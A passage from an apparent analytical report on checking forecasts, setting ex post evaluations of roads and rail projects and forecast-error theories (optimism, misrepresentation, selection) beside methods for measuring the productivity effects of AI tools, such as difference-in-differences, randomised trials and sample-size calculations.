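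The European Commission decided that comparing these results directly with the original cost-benefit analyses would not be informative, because the calculations differed too much. The original analysis of a metro project in Naples, for instance, had left out the digging of the tunnel. The consultants' approach gives a fuller account of each project but is less useful for judging the quality of the forecasting. The ten projects were also not a representative sample. Good data and the willingness of local officials and others to cooperate made up 60 per cent of the selection score, so a badly documented project was less likely to be chosen.

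*The Use of Ex Post Cost-Benefit Analysis to Assess the Long-Term Effects* (Florio and Vignetti, 2013), from an earlier round of these studies, argues that evaluators should choose the alternative to a project using only what people could have known at the time, then calculate how that alternative would have performed using what actually happened. For example, demand for air travel fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone evaluating an airport that was already under way should not treat that fall as a reason to choose "build nothing" as the alternative, but should use the lower passenger numbers to calculate how the chosen alternative would have performed.

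French law has required reviews of large transport projects since 1982. By 2001, government inspectors had found few such reviews and judged them inadequate (Meunier 2010, *Ex-post evaluation of transport infrastructure projects in France*). The law now requires a published review within five years of opening, but the review of the second phase of the Paris–Strasbourg high-speed line came almost nine years after trains started running (Mougard 2025, *Avis de l’IGEDD sur le bilan LOTI*).

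The reviewers of that line also had to choose which forecast to test. They used a ministerial file from 2009 for costs and traffic because the public inquiry in the 1990s had covered both phases together. The choice of forecast can change the result considerably. Meunier found that French roads cost on average 24 per cent more than the estimate at the public inquiry, but only 10 per cent more when he allowed for later ministerial decisions. Often no detailed record of the original calculation survives. IGEDD, the French government's transport and environment inspectorate, reported this problem in its *Bilan des bilans LOTI*, which compared 14 reviews. It recommended that project owners keep all the data needed for a later check and explain any gap of more than 10 per cent in costs or traffic.

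### What carries over to AI

Most of the paperwork used to check roads and railways would also suit an AI deployment, including a register, a plan, a baseline and an archive of the original calculation. The government's £45 billion figure is hard to check partly because officials published no such register. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to plan the baseline early, since a department can often deploy software quickly and leave little time to measure what came before.

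The comparison of two differences also works for AI. The surveyors' tool brought 4 extra reports a week instead of the promised 20. Half of the missing 16 are in the "with" row, where sales fell 8 short of the forecast. The other half are missing because the supplier assumed that sales without the tool would stay at 100, when they would probably have risen to 108.

A road has an opening day that separates before from after, but an AI tool often does not. Staff may use free chatbots before their employer buys anything, the employer may hand out licences over many months, and the supplier may replace the underlying model at any time. A single study after three years would average the effects of several products. Under the guidance, evaluators should name the model and how people used it, and repeat the evaluation as the tool changes. A dated log of licences and model updates would help them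 match changes in output to changes in the software. They can also often control who gets access and when, which is an advantage over road evaluators.

A road also stays in one place, so evaluators can draw a line on the map across the new road and the routes parallel to it, then count the vehicles crossing that line to see whether traffic has merely moved from one road to another. People use an AI assistant for emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes, so evaluators can't draw such a line around it. The nearest equivalent is to count the whole team's output, so that work that has moved from one colleague to another doesn't look like a gain.

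The comparison group is a harder problem because rival surveyors can buy AI tools too, whereas widening one road does not widen the others in its region. Suppose half of the comparison firms, which averaged 108 reports, had been using software as good as the firm's own. Without any AI, a firm would have sold about 104 reports, and the effect of AI would be 8 reports, not 4. Both figures are useful. The firm gained 4 reports by buying the tool when many of its rivals already had one, while 8 is closer to what a national forecast such as BCG's describes. The evaluation plan should state which kind of gain the promoter claimed.

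The sixty-year appraisal period is less of a problem for AI. A road's cost comes first and its benefits follow for decades, while a firm pays for a software subscription in the year it uses it. An evaluator could observe most of the subscription's costs and benefits after two or three years. This is less true of a data centre or a large training programme, which is paid for at the start.

None of these methods would test the biggest claims for AI, which are about growth in the whole economy. The Commission's consultants left wider economic effects, such as new jobs, out of their calculations because they had no solid evidence that the projects had caused them. England's road evaluators have been doing this work for 24 years and are still testing ways to measure such effects for a single road.

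## What checks on past infrastructure found, and why forecasts missed

The 85 large road schemes that opened in England between 2002 and 2014 were good value, though less so than their business cases had promised. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) puts their benefits at about £3 for every £1 spent. For the schemes with full figures, which cost £10.1 billion, evaluators valued the time that drivers will save over the life of the roads at £23.0 billion and the collisions avoided at £5.1 billion. Planners had forecast time savings of £32.7 billion, so the evaluators' figure was 30 per cent lower.

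The roads mostly worked as designed. On the 21 to 29 schemes with detailed enough forecasts, drivers at peak times saved about 3 minutes a journey, as planners had expected, but fewer drivers used the roads than forecast. Traffic after opening was within 15 per cent of the forecast, the official standard of accuracy, on 59 per cent of schemes, and forecasts were too high more often than too low. Many planners had assumed that traffic would keep growing as it had before 2008, but it fell in the recession and did not begin to recover until 2013. This one wrong assumption about national traffic affected many of the 85 schemes at once, so they are far from 85 independent tests.

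Schemes cost £124 million on average, as forecast. A rough calculation from the totals gives a forecast benefit-cost ratio of about 3.8 and an actual ratio of about 2.9, so the forecast was about 30 per cent too high.

Across all the schemes, safety benefits were 14 per cent higher than forecast, but most of those evaluations did not allow for the national fall in collisions. On 31 schemes where evaluators did allow for it, planners had forecast 443 fewer injury collisions a year on the new roads and those around them, and evaluators found 132 fewer. Planners predicted the effect on the improved stretches much better than the effect on nearby roads. For the improved stretches of 26 schemes, they forecast 108 fewer collisions, and evaluators found 100 fewer.

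Councils' own schemes show a smaller shortfall, but there is less evidence for it. Only 10 of the 36 schemes in the Department for Transport's 2025 study reported value for money after opening. Their median benefit-cost ratio was 5.2, compared with a forecast of 6.4, mainly because the business cases had overestimated the benefits. Nobody knows whether the other 26 did better or worse. Most councils did not estimate what would have happened without the scheme, and the pandemic disrupted much of the later data.

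Smart motorways have saved drivers far less time than planners forecast. They use variable speed limits and, in most cases, traffic on the hard shoulder to fit more vehicles onto an existing road. Transport Action Network, a campaign group, compiled a table of National Highways' evaluations that includes 11 five-year studies with both a forecast and a result. Planners had forecast time savings worth £9.8 billion for these schemes, but the evaluators found £2.0 billion, less than the £2.4 billion the schemes cost to build. Drivers lost time on seven of the 11. One stretch of the M25 accounts for slightly more than the whole £2.0 billion. The other ten schemes together had a loss of £88 million, against a forecast gain of £7.6 billion.

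Part of that loss may come from the older before-and-after method, if the evaluators used it here, or from the pandemic, since some schemes reached their five-year mark during it. Either one seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly £8 billion.

### Two thousand projects

Most of the argument about infrastructure forecasts concerns a much larger collection, the 2,062 public projects in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021). The projects come from 104 countries and date from 1927 to 2013. Flyvbjerg and Bester divided each project's actual construction cost by the cost forecast when someone decided to build it, and its actual first-year benefits by the forecast benefits. For a railway, the benefit is the number of passengers. The last column below is the cost ratio divided by the benefit ratio, which shows roughly how far the forecast benefit-cost ratio was too high.

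| Type of project | Actual ÷ forecast cost | Actual ÷ forecast benefit | Projects with benefit data | Forecast ratio too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 4 | 236% |
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 84 | 120% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 74 | 112% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 23 | 68% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 23 | 45% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 26 | 38% |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 20 | 37% |
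| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 532 | 29% |

Flyvbjerg and Bester summarise this as an overestimate of 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the project type. Half the types fall below that range, including roads, which supply two-thirds of the projects with benefit data. The top figure comes from four bus schemes. Only 327 projects have data on both cost and benefit, so the last column mostly compares the costs of one group with the benefits of another. The dam figure is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives an average overrun of 85 per cent and the table gives 96.

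The road row matches the English result of about 30 per cent, but for a different reason. Roads in the international data cost a quarter more than forecast and carried nearly as much traffic as planners expected, whereas English roads cost what was forecast but carried less traffic than expected.

One year of use is a short record for infrastructure that lasts 60 years, but Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects that start badly rarely catch up. More than five years after it opened, the Channel Tunnel had 45 per cent of the passengers forecast for its opening year, and after 20 years it had still not reached the forecast.

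### A missed forecast is not always a bad project

The data are not enough to support Flyvbjerg and Bester's conclusion that cost-benefit analysis, as governments practise it, is "worse than worthless" because it leads them to approve projects they should never have started. On their simple average across the eight types, costs were 43 per cent over forecast and benefits 17 per cent under. With errors of that size, a project with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 3 would end up at about 1.7 and still be worth building, while one with a forecast ratio of 1.5 would end up at about 0.9 and cost more than it was worth. The published figures give only the size of the forecast errors, so we cannot tell how many projects fall into each group without also knowing what the benefits were worth.

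They also leave out running costs, which would make the projects look worse, and any growth in use after the first year, which would make them look better. Time savings on England's roads fell 30 per cent short of forecast, but the roads still returned nearly three times their cost.

Sweden has a better record. Chapman, in *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, collected the results of 228 road and 96 rail projects from the Swedish Transport Administration. Five years after opening, the agency judged that 93 per cent of the road projects with data and 70 per cent of the rail projects had achieved their intended benefits. For the 82 roads with a full set of estimates, the median forecast was a net gain of 0.6 kronor for every krona spent, and the agency's median estimate after five years was 1.6 kronor.

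The Swedish figures also warrant some caution. The agency that built the roads judged its own projects, with a yes or a no. It made no judgement on almost half of the rail projects, and a figure calculated after five years is still mostly a forecast. Even so, two-thirds of the roads beat their original estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that planners everywhere exaggerate.

Studies disagree about cost overruns partly because they test different forecasts. Chapman found a median overrun of 2.7 per cent on roads, measured from the final decision to start building. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from the day they first entered the national plan. Their estimated cost rose by almost 60 per cent on average before construction began, although half rose by 20 per cent or less. The government rarely cancels a project once it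 is in the plan, so in practice it had chosen these projects based on the early estimates. Eliasson, who also works for the agency, sees this early commitment as the root of the problem. Towns and landowners know the project will go ahead, so they can hold out for additions, and project managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design.

### Optimism, deception or selection

Planners with *optimism bias* sincerely expect things to go well, so they forecast low costs and many users. The bias comes from imagining how one's own project will unfold instead of looking up how similar ones turned out. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a rail executive who blamed an overrun on slow construction, unexpected geology and rising prices. They told him that these problems happen on most projects and that his mistake was planning as if they wouldn't.

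In *strategic misrepresentation*, forecasters produce the same numbers on purpose, to win approval. Flyvbjerg's earlier work gave this the larger role. He reported in *Delusions of Success* (2013) that executives faced heavy political pressure to make rosy forecasts. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013), he and his colleagues also argued that forecasts had not improved in 70 years, although people who were merely optimistic would have learned from experience. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian dam, attributes errors to optimism where political pressure is low and to misrepresentation where it is high.

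Both explanations rely on Flyvbjerg's argument in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) that honest errors would spread more evenly around zero, with about as many projects doing better than forecast as worse. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that this is wrong, because honest errors balance out across all proposed projects, but evaluators see only the ones that were built.

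Suppose six proposed roads cost the same, and a government can afford three. Three of the roads would bring benefits of £130 million each, and the other three would bring £100 million each. The forecasters are honest but imprecise. In each group, they overestimate one road's benefits by £30 million, underestimate another's by £30 million, and get the third right.

| Road | True benefit | Forecast | Funded |
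|---|---|---|---|
| A | £130m | £160m | Yes |
| B | £130m | £130m | Yes |
| C | £130m | £100m | No |
| D | £100m | £130m | Yes |
| E | £100m | £100m | No |
| F | £100m | £70m | No |
| Average of all six | £115m | £115m | |
| Average of those funded | £120m | £140m | |

Across the six roads, the forecasts are right on average. The government funds the three with the highest forecasts, A, B and D, expecting £140 million from each, and gets an average of £120 million. The forecasts for C and F were too low, but those roads weren't built. An evaluator who visits A, B and D therefore finds two overestimates and no underestimates, and might well suspect the forecasters.

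Choosing more strictly makes the disappointment worse. If the government had money only for road A, it would expect £160 million and get £130 million. The forecasts are still useful, because the funded roads are better than the average proposal. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove both points for any process in which a noisy forecast influences the choice.

Economists call the same effect in auctions the *winner's curse*, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

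To estimate how large the selection effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 projects that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. With a typical error of 30 per cent, costs were about 15 per cent above forecast, and forecast benefits were about 15 per cent too high. With a typical error of 50 per cent, both figures rose to around 30 per cent. When they enlarged the pool, used a typical error of 40 per cent and picked only one project in ten, costs ran over by almost 40 per cent, which is the average for rail in Flyvbjerg and Bester's table. So selection could account for overruns of that size, but only where forecasts have very large random errors and few of the competing projects are chosen.

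Selection does not explain every row equally well. If governments choose projects by benefit-cost ratio, and the errors in costs and benefits are about the same size, forecasts of both should miss by similar amounts. Road forecasts in the international data missed by 24 per cent on cost and 4 per cent on use. Selection could still produce that gap if governments looked mainly at cost, which Eliasson and Fosgerau think nearly always matters, or if the cost estimates were noisier. Otherwise something else pushed costs up, such as the additions Eliasson describes.

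### How to tell them apart

Optimism, deception and selection would all make completed projects fall short of their forecasts, so finding more shortfalls would not distinguish between them. The most useful evidence would come from unfunded proposals, because optimism and deception would inflate forecasts across all proposals, while selection alone would leave them accurate on average. No one can count traffic on a road that was never built, but an independent forecaster could re-estimate every proposal before any are chosen. Researchers could also study projects that a government approved for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as an election promise. Any bias in those forecasts must have a cause other than selection.

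Unlike the other two explanations, misrepresentation creates a gap between what promoters published and what they believed. Internal drafts or an estimate prepared for a lender might reveal it. If promoters were optimistic, their private figures would match the public ones.

Eliasson and Fosgerau also suggest a test that needs only completed projects. If selection contributes to the overestimates, and forecasters make errors of the same size on good and bad projects, the overestimates should be largest on the projects that turned out worst. In the example, road D was worth £100 million and its forecast was £30 million too high, while the forecasts for A and B were £15 million too high on average. Equal overestimates on good and bad projects would count against selection.

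Some evidence that seems to favour one explanation fits several. Forecasts did not improve over seventy years, which simple optimism does not easily explain, because forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. But selection would produce the same record, because the forecasters would have had no mistake to learn from. Eliasson cites research showing that Norway sharply reduced its overruns by having outsiders review early cost estimates. A good reviewer would correct optimism, expose deception and reduce random error, so the result does not show which of these caused the overruns.

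Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that selection may have affected their sample, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception does occur. Eliasson doubts that anyone can measure how much of the error each causes, but thinks the remedy is the same either way, which is to investigate more projects than you can afford and cancel the ones that get worse. That is probably right for a government spending its own budget. The cause still matters to a checker, because a missed forecast for a project chosen over competitors is weak evidence against the person who made it.

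### Borrowing the record of other projects

In *reference class forecasting*, the forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects, measures how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast to match. A cautious government can use the whole spread of errors instead of the average, and budget enough to have covered, for example, eight out of ten earlier overruns. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this taking the "outside view". Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory for public investments, and Eliasson cites a study that found it reduced British overruns.

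Rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Bester's table cost an average of 1.40 times their forecast and attracted 66% of the expected passengers. Adjusting for both errors would lower a new railway's forecast benefit-cost ratio from 2.0 to 0.94 (2.0 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40), so its costs would exceed its benefits.

The correction improves budgets more than it improves the choice of projects. If the government in the example had cut all six forecasts by a seventh, it would have expected £120 million from each funded road and been right on average. But it would still have funded the same three roads, including D, because an equal cut doesn't change the ranking. Cutting forecasts more for some classes of project than for others, such as more for rail than for roads, can change which projects get funded.

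It is hard to find a reference class of similar past projects for AI. The government's £45 billion forecast for its own services would fall to £43 billion if adjusted by the benefit shortfall for roads, and to £19 billion if adjusted by the shortfall for bus rapid transit, but an AI assistant is no more like a road than a bus system. Road forecasts also missed mainly on construction cost, whereas a department usually knows the price of a software subscription before it signs.

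Use is also a weaker measure of benefit for AI than for roads. Drivers save time by using a faster road, so a vehicle count is a fair first measure of the benefit. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of staff with a licence who open the tool, and a department could meet that forecast exactly without producing any more than before. Unlike a finished road, the tool may also improve after the forecast, so the forecast could turn out too high or too low.

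The argument about selection applies to AI better than any percentage from infrastructure studies does. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely, which gives governments very different figures to choose from, and the British government quoted the top of the IMF's range. Even if every economist involved was honest and careful, a figure chosen for a press release because it is large will probably be too high.

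A department could start building a proper reference class of its own by recording the forecast and the measured result for each AI tool it buys. Ten such pairs would be a small sample, but they would be a better guide to the next tool than data on 532 roads.

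## Choosing what to compare with

To measure the effect of an AI tool, a department needs to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by looking at similar people who did not get the tool. Employers often decide which staff get new software and when, so they can arrange the comparison before the rollout starts.

Suppose workers who adopt a tool go from 100 units of output a week to 118, while colleagues without it go from 100 to 110. A before-and-after study reports a gain of 18. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change among the non-adopters:

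effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Here that is (118 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 8.

The two groups need not start at the same level. If the non-adopters had gone from 80 to 90, the estimated effect would still be 8 units when comparing growth in units. When comparing percentage growth, evaluators would apply the non-adopters' 12.5 per cent to the adopters, expect them to reach 112.5, and estimate an effect of only 5.5 units. Evaluators should choose between units and percentages before they see the data.

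The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the tool the adopters' output would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' did. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, but an evaluator can check whether the two groups' output changed by similar amounts before the rollout. If the adopters were at 95 a year earlier and the non-adopters at 98, the adopters' output was already growing by 3 units a year more than their colleagues'. Had that continued, the tool would account for only 5 of the 8 units.

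With data for many earlier periods, evaluators can compare the gap between the groups in each period with the gap just before the rollout, then test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) runs this test on simulated firms, with effects that the researchers set. The test statistic for 28 differences was 23, below the average of about 28 expected from chance alone, so there was no sign of diverging trends. Finding no divergence is weaker evidence when the early data are few or noisy. The test also can't detect something that happened at the same moment as the rollout, such as a big new contract that led the firm to buy the tool.

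### Four ways to get a comparison group

| Design | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of access | An employer willing to withhold the tool from some staff, and enough staff | Few people take up the offer, or the control group finds its own AI |
| Random encouragement to use | An invitation or course that changes how many people use the tool | The push barely changes use, or improves work in other ways |
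| Staggered rollout | Start dates unrelated to how well teams are doing | Keen teams go first, and soon nobody is left to compare with |
| Natural interruption | A sudden outside event that affects some people and not others | The event is short, and people find ways round it |

Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends, because chance alone decides who gets the tool. What chance decides, though, is who gets the offer, and many people ignore it. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gave half of 7,137 office workers an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings for six months. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), reported that people who used the tool spent 3 fewer hours a week on email. Averaged over everyone with access, the saving was 1.4 hours.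 Evaluators move between the two figures with a division:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ difference in use between the groups

The two savings imply that the offer raised use by a little under half. BCG's formula multiplies the uplift by adoption, so the uplift should be the effect on users. Using the effect of the offer would count the non-users twice. A department deciding whether to buy everyone a licence should instead use the 1.4-hour saving.

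If the employer won't withhold the tool, an evaluator can still randomly choose who gets a training course or a reminder, and use the same division. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) randomly chose some of 515 fast-growing startups and told them how other companies had reorganised production around AI. Those firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the others. If the information also prompted founders to reorganise work that has nothing to do with AI, the division would wrongly count any resulting improvement as an effect of AI.

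Usage targets are a risky form of encouragement. As *When Less Is More* (2026) points out, workers can meet them by repeating prompts or asking trivial questions. Recorded use then rises more than real use, so dividing by the rise in recorded use understates the effect.

In a staggered rollout, teams get the tool on different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses the adoption dates of 718 companies in this way. Employers accept the design easily because everyone gets the tool in the end. Evaluators should compare each team only with teams that do not have the tool yet, because teams that already have it may still be improving as they learn to use it. Suppose Team A gets the tool in January, and its output rises from 100 to 105 by June and to 110 by December. Team B stays at 100 until it gets the tool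 in July, then reaches 105 by December. Both teams gained 5 in the second half of the year, so an evaluator who compared Team B with Team A would wrongly conclude that the tool had no effect.

Sometimes an outside event takes the tool away, as when Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about four weeks in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with output elsewhere in Europe. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, count this among the few studies in which AI helped experienced people more than beginners. The ban was an imperfect experiment because Italians could get round it with software that hides a user's location. Losing a tool overnight also disrupts people who have built their routines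 around it, so their productivity may fall by more than it rose when they adopted the tool.

### How many people

A comparison can be fair and still be too small to detect the gain. The usual formula for a trial with two equal groups is:

workers in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of output ÷ gain to detect)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of the stated size. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of workers needed. If the standard deviation of output between workers is 40 per cent of the mean, detecting a gain of 3 per cent takes 15.7 × (40 ÷ 3)², or about 2,800 workers in each group, and detecting a gain of 15 per cent takes about 110.

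The table shows how the numbers change in less tidy conditions. Each row alters one thing from the top row.

| Condition | To detect 3% | To detect 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access uses the tool, and no one else does | 2,800 | 110 |
| Evaluators adjust for each worker's earlier output (correlation 0.7) | 1,400 | 60 |
| Only 40% of those with access use it | 17,400 | 700 |
| 90% of the group with access use AI, and so do 40% of the controls | 11,000 | 450 |
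| Encouragement raises use by only 10 points | 280,000 | 11,000 |

Promoters often quote gains on single tasks, which makes a trial look easier than it is. BCG's default uplift is 15 per cent, but if AI can help with only 30 per cent of the work, the gain on the whole job is 4.5 per cent. Detecting that takes about 1,200 workers in each group.

### Customer support and software developers

The customer-support study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond is the best-known staggered rollout. A large software firm gave its support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, with some agents getting it earlier than others. The economist Alex Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that, across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14 to 15 per cent on average. The least experienced agents gained 30 to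 35 per cent, while the most skilled gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly in some cases. The sample was easily large enough to detect the average gain. However, the assistant predates ChatGPT, and the work was unusually well suited to such a study because agents work in text and a computer counts every resolved problem.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt the tool. The measure was pull requests, the bundles of code that developers submit for colleagues to review. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more of them, with a standard error of 10.3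 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 6 and 46 per cent.

The interval is wide partly because the number of pull requests varies so much. At Microsoft the average was 0.86 a week with a standard deviation of 1.49, or 173 per cent of the mean, compared with 40 per cent in the formula's example. Take-up was also low, with only 8.5 per cent of the Microsoft developers who had access signing up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5 per cent, but by April so many developers in the control group were asking for Copilot that the company ended the trial early.

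Cui and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis on the same developers, comparing those who had started using Copilot with those who hadn't, whether or not the lottery was the reason.

| Company | Gain, using random assignment | Gain, using difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (1,746 developers) | 27% (13) | 8% (2) |
| Accenture (320) | 18% (19) | 53% (9) |
| Manufacturer (3,054) | 54% (43) | 2% (2) |
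| Combined | 26% (10) | 6% (2) |

The difference-in-differences estimate looks much more precise, but it is well below the randomised estimate at two companies and well above it at the third. Chance may explain some of this. The two methods also measure the effect on different people, since the randomised estimate covers only those who took up Copilot because of the offer. But no standard correction would convert one estimate into the other, and an evaluator who had only the difference-in-differences estimates would not know whether each was too high or too low.

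The 26 per cent estimate also has weaknesses. The researchers registered the trials only after they had run, so the measure and the method of analysis were not fixed in advance. They left a second Accenture trial out of the main estimate because the company had laid off 42 per cent of the participants and data on Copilot use were missing. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21 per cent.

### What the control group gets

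*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments run at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer randomised shoppers, or in one experiment products, instead of employees. Detailed sales data exist for five of the experiments.

| Use of AI | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales |
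|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no service was available | 44,614 shoppers | +16.3% |
| Rewriting search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million shoppers | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | 4.8 million shoppers | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages | Messages written by staff | 13.7 million shoppers | +1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |
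| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5%, not distinguishable from zero |

Most of the chatbot's 16.3 per cent gain comes from giving shoppers a way to get their questions answered. Fang and colleagues found that the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Shoppers who had the chatbot with a human to fall back on spent 11.5 per cent more than those served only by humans, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. A firm that already answers its customers' questions should expect a gain nearer 11.5 per cent than 16.3.

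The marketing trial shows how large a sample a test can need. Few people buy anything on the day they get a message, so the standard deviation of spending was $1.51 against an average of about 3 cents. By the formula, detecting a true gain of 1.6 per cent would take about 220 million shoppers in each group. The retailer also sent AI-written messages to only 40 per cent of the treatment group, which diluted the effect. For the two experiments without detailed data, the retailer's analysts reported 15 per cent more success in contesting disputed card payments and 5.2 per cent higher customer satisfaction from live translation, with no test of significance.

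### Trials of current models

Since these trials, suppliers have moved from assistants that suggest text to agents, programs that carry out a whole task. Good experiments on agents are still scarce. In August 2026, Bennett and colleagues registered *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), a one-day trial at an Indian IT services firm. They randomly assigned 849 employees to work without AI, 2,977 to use Copilot with only the weakest of three Claude models, and 2,980 to use it with all three. Participants wrote code for 14 tasks, which was graded with hidden tests. The registry entry, last updated on 10 August, gives no results.

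People may not volunteer if they expect to work without AI. The design deals well with this common problem, because each person learned their group only on logging in. However, the researchers dropped every task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, so the trial will probably understate the gain on ordinary work, which includes easy tasks. The firm also withdrew everyone's existing AI tools without warning. Like the Italian programmers, people used to AI may do worse without it than if they had never had it, which would raise the estimated gain.

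*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in normal work without random assignment. It compares engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026 with engineers who never used them, using a statistical model to predict from the second group's output what the first group would have done without the tools. The gain in merged pull requests lasted through the study period, whereas He and colleagues found that an early gain from Cursor, another coding tool, faded within a few months in open-source projects. The comparison is still between enthusiasts and people who declined a free tool for months. If some engineers installed an agent that week because a busy project was starting, the model would count the extra work as the agent's effect.

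Teams that are keen on AI differ from other teams in ways that evaluators can partly measure. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) builds on a study that matched 401 open-source projects adopting coding agents to 606 that had not. Among the adopters, projects that also stored written instructions for the AI were far more popular and more active beforehand than the rest. Difference-in-differences removes gaps that stay constant, but a team that writes careful instructions for its AI may also be improving its testing and hiring, and the method would not remove the effects of those changes.

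Alibaba randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent that answered customers' chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes 680,676 chats over 17 days in August 2024, but only 647 workers. The number of workers matters more for the sample size because one worker's chats resemble each other. With equal groups and the 40 per cent variation assumed earlier, a trial with 647 workers could reliably detect a gain of about 9 per cent or more. The company gave the agent to everybody the day after the trial, so the experiment can't measure the agent's later effect.

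### Control groups that change during the study

Private use of AI in the control group shrinks the measured gain, as it did when the surveyors' rivals had similar software. If 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other use equally good tools, the comparison shows only half the effect of using them. An evaluator can ask staff what they use, promising no penalty for their answers, and check software logs. Forbidding AI may drive away the people who gain most from it. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found that more developers were refusing to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low.

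Effects also spill over between colleagues. A developer with an agent may submit twice as much code, which colleagues in the control group then have to review. This lowers their own output and makes the agent's benefit look larger than it is. If agent users share tips with the control group, the benefit looks smaller than it is. Assigning whole teams reduces both problems but needs more people, because teammates' output tends to rise and fall together. Evaluators multiply the sample size by 1 + (team size − 1) × the correlation between teammates. With the 6.2 people in an average Microsoft team and a correlation of 0.1, the 110 workers become about 170. Spillovers were a smaller concern for Fang and colleagues, who estimate that shoppers who bought something while in a treatment group made up less than 3 per cent of the retailer's active customers.

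If an employer replaces the tool partway through a study, evaluators can report separate results for the periods before and after the switch, though each result will rest on less data. Where almost everyone already uses AI, evaluators can compare one model with another. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) does this for developers' everyday work and states its finding in the title. Such a comparison helps a firm decide whether to pay for an upgrade, but it can't test a forecast of what AI adds compared with no AI.

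### Assigning the work instead of the workers

Workplace experiments are expensive, and *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that the firms willing to run them are mostly large. A firm of ten surveyors does not have 110 people for each group, but it could randomly choose half of its reports to write with the drafting tool. If the hours per report vary by 40 per cent, 220 reports are enough to detect a 15 per cent saving, which would take just over two weeks at 100 reports a week. Detecting a 3 per cent saving would take more than a year.

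A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening worked this way on a much larger scale. As Imas recounts, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual reading of their scans by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. With AI, radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings, and screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. Counting both readings and cancers let the researchers check that the saving in work did not come from missing cancers.

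Surveyors who see the tool's drafts on Monday may reuse its phrases on Tuesday, when the lottery assigns them to write without it, and that would make the time saving look smaller than it is. The trial would also measure only the hours spent on each report. To find out whether the tool helps the firm sell more reports, the manager would still need to compare the firm with others.

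## Measuring output instead of asking people how much time they saved

A good comparison group is of little use if nobody measures the work. The surveyors' manager can count reports and hours, but governments testing AI assistants have mostly asked users to guess how many minutes the software saved them. In Britain, two teams of officials evaluated the same assistant over the same three months and reached quite different conclusions.

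### Twenty-six minutes a day

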